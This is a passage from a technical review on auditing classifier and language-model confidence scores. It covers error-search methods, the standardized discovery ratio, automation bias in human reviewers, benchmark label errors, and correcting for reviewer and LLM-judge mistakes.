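Suppose four outputs, each with a confidence of 0.9, form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. Finding an error in the first pair earns 1.8. A second error in the same pair adds nothing, while an error in the other pair adds another 1.8. Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward, without the deduction for time, would be 1 for each error.

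Bansal and Weld's algorithm always checks the output with the highest expected gain, and updates its estimates as the labels come in. Across four data sets similar to those in the earlier study, it earned 24% to 46% more of the coverage reward than the bandit method. On average, it earned 61% of what a search given the location of every error could earn. The comparison with the bandit method is a little unfair, because that method wasn't designed to maximise coverage. The bandit method did worse on this measure than checking the least confident outputs first.

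### Whether there are more errors than expected

Both algorithms count any wrong output with a confidence above 0.65 as a success. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that this misunderstands what a confidence score is for. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of its outputs at 0.65 confidence and 2% at 0.98. A search that finds errors at those rates only confirms that the scores are accurate. An operator can plan for these errors because the scores already give their frequency, but can't plan for errors in excess of it.

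To measure the excess, they divide the number of errors found by the number that the scores predict for the same outputs:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_i (1 - c_i)}$$

They call this the standardized discovery ratio. It adapts the standardized mortality ratio, which compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. A ratio of 1 means the checked outputs were wrong as often as their scores implied, and a higher ratio means the scores were too high for those outputs.

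The ratio changes how the reviews in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs look:

| Outputs checked | Mean confidence | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 below the threshold | 0.70 | 600 | 640 | 1.07 |
| Random 200 of the 8,000 accepted | 0.98 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |

Reviewers found far more errors below the threshold, but the scores had predicted almost all of them. The 14 errors above the threshold show much more serious overconfidence.

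With few checks, the ratio can be high by chance. One error among ten outputs scored at 0.98 confidence gives a ratio of 5, but a calibrated model would produce at least one error in ten such outputs 18% of the time.

Some of the errors in other studies easily pass this test. In *Beat the Machine*, the expected number of errors at 100% confidence is zero, so even one is too many. In Okutomi's study, GPT-4.1 mini's errors with a confidence of at least 0.8 also pass, as they made up 21% of its answers. For a calibrated model, the expected share would be at most 20%, and it would reach that only if every answer had a confidence of exactly 0.8. The true excess must be larger, because many of GPT-4.1 mini's answers would have had higher or lower scores, and both reduce the expected number.

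Maurer and Bennette also designed a search for this excess. Each error found at confidence $c$ earns a reward of $\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$, and a penalty for leaving parts of the data far from any known error helps spread the search out. If the score were right, someone would expect to check $\frac{1}{1-c}$ outputs to find an error, which is about 3 at a confidence of 0.65 and 100 at 0.99. The rewards at those two confidences are 1.05 and 4.61.

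If the model is calibrated, the average reward per check is 0.37 at a confidence of 0.65 and only 0.05 at 0.99, so the search gains little by checking the most confident outputs. If 20% of the outputs at 0.99 are wrong, the average reward there rises to 0.92. The search estimates error rates from the labels collected so far and checks outputs where the expected gain is highest.

Before testing their own search, they reran Bansal and Weld's search algorithm on its original four data sets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 outputs from each and allowed 100 checks per sample. Contrary to Bansal and Weld's findings, checking the least confident outputs first, starting just above 0.65 confidence, produced a higher coverage reward on all four data sets than the algorithm, which was designed to maximise that reward.

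Maurer and Bennette attribute the simple search's success to the reward, which depends on the confidence of the outputs near an error rather than the confidence of the error itself. An error with a confidence of 0.66 is easy to find and can still earn a large reward if it resembles many confident outputs. This explains how the simple search can do better, but not why it did worse in the original experiment.

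On two of the four data sets, both made up of short texts about films, the models were most overconfident at confidence scores just above 0.65, and all the methods, including their own search, found errors at similar ratios. On the book reviews and the photographs, where there was more overconfidence at higher scores, their search usually had the highest ratio. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit method and the least-confident-first search. An operator doesn't know in advance which pattern of overconfidence a model will show, which is a reason to prefer a search that works for both.

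### Later searches by people and language models

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined the two approaches by giving people a hint about how the model works. Their software learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker sees a review that fits the rule. If it is actually negative, the worker reports an error. Otherwise, the worker rewrites it to be negative while still fitting the rule, for instance as "The best part was the end credits."

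This method scored 67.5% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages, where the score is errors found minus the cost of the workers' time. The rules helped a lot on two of the three data sets. A bandit algorithm chose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the workers and the rules.

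Rewriting works for text but is much harder for photographs. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) compared how a model and people describe the same picture. They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on images that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. It had no correct label to give these, so it got all 529 of them wrong, with a mean confidence of 0.785. Its scores implied about 114 errors, which gives a discovery ratio of 4.7.

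To find such pictures, the researchers made two lists of the images most similar to each picture, one based on the classifier's features and the other on captions that people had written for an existing data set. They treated the classifier's label as suspect when the two lists had little in common. They added the 100 most suspect pictures to the training set with labels taken from the captions, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process.

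Adding only pictures of the three missing categories raised accuracy from 46% to 83% by the fifth round, but this requires knowing which categories are missing. Without that knowledge, reaching 82% took ten rounds. The classifier's confidence in its remaining mistakes on the new categories also fell to about the same level as for its other mistakes, so a confidence threshold could catch more of them.

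Language models can now do some of the work that these studies gave to people. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave either human participants or GPT-3.5 Turbo confident errors made by two smaller models, BERT and Llama 2 7B. The person or model had to explain what might have caused the error, suggest other ways the classifier might fail, and write new training examples to match. These examples increased the training data by 2%.

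After retraining, the number of errors with a confidence above 0.65 fell by 23% on average with GPT-3.5's examples and 22% with the human ones. Only adding known errors to the training data, with the right labels, reduced the number by 7% to 9%. The human examples cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46. People did better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse, which GPT-3.5 missed. On a less familiar task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, some participants misunderstood what to do, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors by 5%.

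Maurer and Bennette's objection applies here too, because Lippmann and colleagues did not compare the number of errors with the number expected. A model that became less confident about everything would also make fewer errors above 0.65 confidence, even if it made just as many errors overall. Software had also altered the test texts to provoke errors, so the reduction on ordinary texts could be different.

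Training a classifier on labels from language models can also increase the share of its errors that it makes with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers for TikTok content trained on human labels with others trained on language-model labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from a GPT model and 21% to 39% with labels from a Qwen model. Even classifiers that made fewer errors overall showed this pattern. An operator who switches to machine labels could therefore see accuracy improve while a larger share of the remaining errors escapes review.

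### Why a search cannot measure the error rate

A search for errors looks where they are likely, which makes it useful for finding them but a poor guide to how common they are. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search, although it ignores confidence. The method writes questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, then looks for paragraphs similar to those that a language model got wrong. Across eight models, the average error rate on the resulting questions was 38%, compared with 30% for an earlier search method called AutoBencher. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42% and 26%. The higher rates show that the new search is better at finding errors, but neither method's rate measures how often these models get facts from Wikipedia wrong overall.

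A high discovery ratio has the same limitation. In the earlier example of the model that confuses minutes with hours, a search that checks 50 of the affected questions will find 50 errors where the constant score of 0.8 predicts ten, for a ratio of 5. The score is far too high for those questions, but it still matches the model's accuracy across all its answers.

Labels from a search for errors can distort recalibration. Suppose people search the 8,000 accepted outputs in the earlier example, which have a mean confidence of 0.98, and submit 400, of which 27% are wrong. An isotonic map fitted to these labels would lower a score of 0.98 to 0.73, although the random audit estimated accuracy at 0.93. Adding the 200 audited outputs to the 400 submissions would raise the recalibrated score only to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, either map would send every accepted output to review because of errors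 that mostly come from a few places.

Weighting cannot fix this when workers choose what to submit, because nobody knows how likely they were to pick each output, and a review that a worker has rewritten was never among the system's outputs. Weighting comes closer to working for Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, which picks at random within each group, so the operator could weight each group's error rate by the group's size. But the number of checks in a group depends on what the earlier checks found, which biases the estimates. Suppose a reviewer checks one output in a group where half are wrong, and checks a second only if the first was wrong. The estimated error rate then averages 37.5% instead of 50%, because checking stops with an estimate of 0% whenever the first output is correct.

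Attenberg and colleagues warn that retraining a model on too many of the worst errors found by a search can be catastrophic, much as a few extreme points can ruin a fitted line. They add that some training methods benefit from giving errors extra weight, and Han and colleagues' results show that adding errors to the training data can work well. Any retrained model produces new scores, which need their own check against a random sample.

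An operator can still use a search to improve the scores by following up its findings with random samples. Suppose many of the errors it finds involve one type of accident, and software can identify 400 of the 8,000 accepted injury reports as that type. Reviewers then check a fresh random sample of 100 of those reports and find 60 wrong, and a random 200 of the other 7,600 and find eight wrong. That gives an estimated 240 errors in the first group and 304 in the second, or 6.8% of all accepted reports. The operator can lower the score to 0.40 for that type of accident and to 0.96 for the rest, instead of giving all of them 0.93.

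## Experiments on how a displayed confidence score changes a reviewer's judgment

Audits and searches only work if reviewers recognise wrong outputs as wrong. In the earlier example of 8,000 accepted outputs, reviewers checked 200 and found 14 errors, where a mean confidence of 0.98 implied four. Suppose they had seen the score beside each output and accepted ten of the 14 wrong ones because the score was high. The measured error rate would have been

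$$0.07 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{14}\right) = 0.02,$$

which is exactly what the score implies. The operator would have concluded that the score was right and left it alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Anchoring is the more general tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either can make a reviewer agree with a wrong output. Several experiments have measured how much a displayed confidence score increases this agreement.

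### Scores that are too high

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 participants to pick which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

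People followed wrong suggestions 28% of the time when the scores were calibrated and 41% of the time when they were ten points too high. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the higher scores likely caused the difference. After a round of practice, only 11 of the 42 people in the overconfident group said that the AI was overconfident.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and showed them after each practice photograph whether the AI's answer was right. This time 31 of 42 people recognised the overconfidence, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they also rejected more right ones, so their final accuracy was no better. Warning people that the scores are too high is therefore not a substitute for correcting the scores.

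In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles. They called a label calibrated if it marked right advice as high confidence or wrong advice as low confidence, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

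They also computed an index of automation bias, which compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The index was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker because everyone saw the same label on a given puzzle, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. The index for medium confidence was 0.07, lower than for low confidence, which the labels alone don't easily explain.

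### Probabilities, explanations and past performance

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether reviewers do better with more information about an AI's answer. The study had 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student solved ten visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. Four of the groups saw an AI's answer to each puzzle, and four of the ten answers were wrong.

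Students who also saw a written explanation from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 out of 80), while those who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5% (30 out of 80). The differences among the four AI groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a specialised image model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what was displayed. The image model often spread its probabilities over several options, so many of the errors its users corrected may not have been high-confidence answers.

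The order changed when the researchers gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was again right on six out of ten:

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI errors corrected | Agreement with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Probability of each option | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 36.2% | 68.3% |
| Explanation by a language model | 47.5% | 89.2% |

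On these questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which makes this the better test of confident errors. Explanations may have helped because a reader can check a written argument against a written question, which is harder with a visual pattern. Even so, students with the best explanations failed to correct more than half of the errors. (Some of them may have rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one. That would count as a failure here, but in an audit it would still flag the output.)

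Another option is to tell reviewers how the system has done on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for doctors. It bases the recommendation on a study of 272 people in which stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The original report of that study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes more mixed results.

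Participants used a table of facts about each of 40 people, such as age, education and working hours, to decide whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these errors so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both misleadingly high in four cases and both suitably low in the other four.

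The first column of figures below shows each group's average score. The other two are estimates from the paper's regression results for a 37-year-old (the average age) who got 7.5 out of 10 practice cases right.

| What participants saw | Decisions right | Confident errors caught | Less confident errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | 16% | 37% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 12% | 30% |
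| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 6% | 49% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 9% | 51% |

Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people helped more than showing its overall accuracy, but the plain confidence score did at least as well. Both made people better at catching errors where the displayed figure was low and worse at catching errors where it was high. Each group caught about two of the eight errors. People's scores improved mainly because they followed the AI more often when it was right.

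In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases were more likely to accept a confident error than people who saw only its answer. The paper describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. At most, that is true compared with showing the confidence score, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

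This result is bad for anyone who wants to use such reviews to check a score. If reviewers caught 6% of confident errors, they would probably find only one of the 14 in the audit of 200 outputs, and the model would look underconfident. If they saw the answer but not the score, they would find about two. However, guessing incomes is difficult, and some participants would have made the same mistakes without any AI.

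### Experts

People with more relevant knowledge might rely less on an AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested this with nine readers of brain scans. Each read the same 20 scans twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

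Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with the false marking. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

This does not establish that experience makes people immune, because each group had so few readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

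A reviewer who agrees with a model's wrong answer may have been wrong without it too. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had already been wrong without the model, so the prediction could have changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in at most 12 readings.

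All 93 are a problem for calibration, because an operator who used the final diagnoses as labels would count those wrong predictions as correct. Hiding the prediction would certainly help with the 12. It might also help with some of the 81, since a pathologist who makes a different mistake from the model still disagrees with it, which can prompt another look.

Experts do not always defer to a machine more than to a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared radiologists' second opinions after a first reading by either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. An operator who hides the model's answer from a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer too.

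### Hiding the answer and the score

In a blind review, the reviewer sees only the input (e.g. the injury report), not the model's answer or its confidence, and chooses a label. The operator then compares the reviewer's label with the model's.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's apparent accuracy changes when the people labelling the data see its suggestions. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some groups saw the model's suggested labels, and others labelled without them.

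The researchers then used each group's labels to grade the models. On 200 excerpts from New York, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels.) Against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, the same GPT-4 output scored 0.79. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Taking a majority vote of five reviewers did not prevent the increase, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

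These themes are open to interpretation, so the lower score isn't necessarily the true one. Some people may have seen a suggestion and correctly realised they had missed something. But the higher score isn't an independent check on the model, because the model helped produce the labels.

A milder option is to hide only the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. When the AI was wrong, they made the right diagnosis 53% of the time if they saw its answer and 62% if the system withheld it. However, withholding answers also increased missed diagnoses (false negatives). This approach is of little use for auditing high-confidence outputs, because a system that withholds its answer when it is unsure will still show its most confident errors.

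How much longer a blind review takes depends on how much work the model's answer would have saved the reviewer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported averaging 26 minutes to read a CT scan and write the report by themselves, and 13 minutes when they could edit an AI's draft. At those rates, 200 blind readings would take about 88 hours instead of 44. An audit that needs only a diagnosis should take less time.

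In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt on their own and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of that difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, but there is no sign that the suggestions saved time.

The bigger drawback of blind review is that some reviewers are worse at the task than the model. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, students working alone got 24.6% right. Their blind reviews would be independent, but most of their disagreements with an accurate model would be their own mistakes.

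### Judging before seeing the answer

In some reviews, people commit to a judgment, see the model's answer, and can then change their minds. They still get the model's help, and having already formed a view might make them harder to sway.

Making people judge first does not stop them from following an AI's errors, as the experiments of Li and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues show. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found the same with images of skin lesions. Participants got 53% right on their own and 67% after seeing the answers of an AI that was right on 12 out of 15 images. Their accuracy rose on every image the AI got right and fell on every image it got wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced readers' accuracy by 4.8 points from their first answers, and by 9.6 points among students.

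A direct comparison also found little benefit in having people make their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's prediction straight away, and others made their own first. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

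In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases (38%). They then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those, leaving 104 disagreements (8% of all cases). The first judgment is the useful one for checking a confidence score, because it is as independent as a blind review if the operator keeps a record of it.

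Neither figure is the AI's error rate. Of the 395 diagnoses that clinicians accepted, 379 were right, so most of the first disagreements were the clinicians' mistakes. Overall, the AI's help corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and turned 46 right ones wrong. The net effect was good for patients, but an operator who kept only the final diagnoses would have lost most of the disagreements that could reveal a confident error. Keeping both the first and second diagnoses lets the operator use the second for the patient and have someone else settle the disagreements before using them as labels.

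This takes as long as a blind review plus a second look at each case where the two answers differ. In the ear study, reviewers would have needed to take a second look at more than a third of the cases.

### Planting known errors

An operator can also measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known errors in the outputs they review. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors, they may be missing about half of the real ones, and the operator can adjust the measured error rate upward to account for this.

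In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make. People caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures to count.

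The adjustment for missed errors depends on which kind of error is planted. Suppose reviewers find 14 errors among 200 outputs. If they catch 82% of errors, the true number is about 17, but if they catch 31%, it is about 45. Wrong digits are the easiest errors to make up, but an operator who planted only those could badly underestimate how many subtle errors reviewers had missed. Errors that the AI made with high confidence, and that an earlier blind review confirmed, would be more realistic. If reviewers can see the scores, the planted errors also need high scores, or the test will not measure how often a high score leads people to accept an error.

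There is less reason to expect planted errors to make reviewers more careful. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no noticeable effect on how many errors people caught later. People who saw three wrong figures were not told so, so planting errors and then pointing out the ones they missed might work better. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either. Asking people to type in the correct figure whenever they reported an error made them report slightly fewer errors, so an audit that only needs to count errors should not require it.

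Planted errors take time to check and produce no new labels. Beck and colleagues' participants averaged 48 seconds per table after the first three. At that rate, adding 50 planted errors to an audit of 200 outputs would add about 40 minutes, or a quarter more work. If reviewers caught 25 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would still run from about 37% to 63%, so a sample in which they found 14 errors could contain between 22 and 38.

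## When a reviewer and a confident model disagree, which one is wrong

Planted errors measure how often reviewers accept a wrong output, but reviewers also reject correct ones. Among a model's highest-confidence outputs, these mistaken rejections can matter more. If 99 out of 100 outputs are correct, a reviewer has 99 chances to reject a correct output and only one to catch a wrong one. An operator who counts every rejection as a model error could lower confidence scores that were right.

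### Label errors that models exposed

Benchmark answer keys contain human mistakes too, and models can help find them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to search ten widely used image, text and audio test sets for examples where a model rated another label much more likely than the recorded one. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest sets, and said whether it showed the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

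On average, 51% of the flagged labels failed this test, which implies that at least 3.3% of all labels in the ten sets were wrong. But the model was not always right when the label was wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, workers rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels, and a majority chose the model's label in only 1,428 of those cases. In a few cases, all five workers agreed on a correction that was wrong.

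Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested whether a model's confidence helps show which side is wrong. Four language models judged whether 640 short texts were factually consistent with a source, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities into one answer and one confidence score. To settle the disputes, two of the researchers independently labelled each disputed example without seeing the original label or the models' answer, then discussed their differences. They agreed on 76% of the examples before the discussion and 93% after it.

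The original label was wrong in a little under half of all disputes, but in over two thirds of those where the models' confidence exceeded 95%. Someone using the original labels to check these high scores would therefore have counted about three times as many confident errors as there were. However, nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with. Every correction changed a label to the models' answer, so the corrections could only raise the models' measured accuracy.

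Even careful relabelling leaves errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel images from 625 ImageNet categories, then look again at those where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators made the final decision after seeing their own label, the original label and two models' answers, without knowing which was which. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

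The same group later relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues found by checking only flagged images. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The new labels aren't fully independent of AI, because annotators could see models' suggestions while they worked.

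*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used these labels to check the images that 66 different classifiers all got wrong. The original label was wrong for 61% of them, compared with 11% of all images. But models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. GPT-5.4 checked about 1,000 of these against authoritative sources, and people then validated the audit. The key was wrong in 24% of cases and right in 65%.

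### The reviewer-error formula

Which side is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer passes correct outputs at rate $s$ and wrong ones at rate $a$. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the share of outputs that the reviewer passes is

$$r = s\theta + a(1-\theta).$$

If a model gives 10,000 outputs a confidence score of 0.99 and 9,900 of them are correct, the score is well calibrated. A reviewer who passes 98% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones would pass 9,702 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, for a recorded accuracy of 97.2%. The score then looks overconfident by 1.8 percentage points, and a recalibration map fitted to these verdicts would lower it to 0.972.

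The reviewer rejected 278 outputs, of which 198 were correct. So when this reviewer and the model disagreed, the reviewer was wrong 71% of the time, despite catching four out of five errors. The same reviewer does much better where the model is less accurate:

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.2% | 71% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 32% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 18% |
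| 70% | 74.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 2% |

As long as a model is more accurate when it is more confident, the reviewer will be wrong in a larger share of disputes at high confidence than at low confidence, even if equally careful with both. This fits what Nahum and colleagues found.

Reviewer errors can also change the shape of a reliability diagram, as the table shows. Judged by this reviewer, a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident at the top of the range and underconfident lower down. The two effects cancel at a true accuracy of 91%, where the reviewer wrongly rejects as many outputs as they wrongly accept.

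### Correcting for the reviewer's errors

If $s$ and $a$ are known, solving the formula for $\theta$ gives the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

In the example, (0.9722 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.99. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for a language model that grades another model's answers.

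The correction can change whether confidence scores look too high. In the earlier audit of 200 accepted outputs with a mean confidence of 0.98, reviewers rejected 14, so the recorded accuracy was 93%. With $s$ = 98% and $a$ = 20%, the corrected accuracy is 93.6%, and the scores are still too high. But if reviewers pass only 95% of correct outputs, the corrected accuracy is 97.3%, close to the mean confidence, and about ten of the 14 rejections were mistakes. An operator would need to know $s$ to within a couple of points to tell these cases apart.

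Measuring it that precisely takes many outputs already known to be correct. Suppose an operator estimates $s$ from 200 such outputs, and the reviewer passes 98% of them. In the 99% example, the uncertainty in $s$ alone leaves a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the corrected accuracy, more than the 1.8 points the correction was meant to remove. Reducing the margin to half a point would take nearly 5,000 known-correct outputs. Having the reviewer check more of the model's other outputs would not help, because the uncertainty is about the reviewer.

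A small gap between $s$ and $a$ makes every uncertainty larger, because the formula divides by that gap. A one-point error in $r$ becomes 1.3 points in the corrected accuracy when the gap is 0.78, and five points when it is 0.20. If the gap is zero, the reviewer passes correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the verdicts carry no information about accuracy.

In a real example from Guo, one person checked the labels of sketches and other images from a difficult benchmark and found 41% of them wrong. On control images with known answers, this person had rejected no correct labels but missed four of the 14 wrong ones. Correcting for these misses raises the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%, with a wide 95% interval of 40% to 90%.

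The formula can also give impossible answers. If the reviewer in the first example passed 99% of a sample, the corrected accuracy would be 101%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work in which human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

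Finally, the rates have to apply to the outputs under review. If reviewers can see the confidence scores, for example, $a$ could differ between confidence bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction goes wrong if a labeller's mistakes are related to the score used to choose the sample. In Guo's study, two language models working together caught 68% of wrong labels on one set of ImageNet photographs, but only one of the 14 that a person found in another benchmark, ImageNet-A. Correcting the models' ImageNet-A verdicts with the rates from the ImageNet photographs gave an estimate of 0% to 3% wrong labels, while the person had found 10%.

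### Replacing the reviewer with another model

A model that grades outputs is much cheaper per verdict than a person, but somebody still has to measure its $s$ and $a$ using outputs of known correctness. Choi and colleagues, who ran the audit simulations described earlier, also tested whether that measurement takes fewer human labels than simply auditing the outputs. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs, on both MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. The judge saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, and said whether the answer was correct.

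For each pair, the researchers divided the number of human labels that a direct random audit needs by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision:

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

The judge saves human labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. This was true of six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. The best result, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time but had an $\eta$ of 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

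The test favored the judges by assuming that their verdicts were free and unlimited, and that finding the right mix of correct and wrong answers for calibration cost nothing. When the researchers included the price of the judge's verdicts, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a minimum that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

An agreement of 84% sounds high, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of the questions. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore agree with the key about 80% of the time without detecting a single error. Here are four invented judges for a model with an accuracy of exactly 80%:

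| Correct answers accepted ($s$) | Wrong answers accepted ($a$) | Agreement with the truth | Human labels needed, relative to a direct audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | Cannot measure accuracy |
| 95% | 60% | 84% | 3.8 times as many |
| 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.8 times as many |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.4 times as many |

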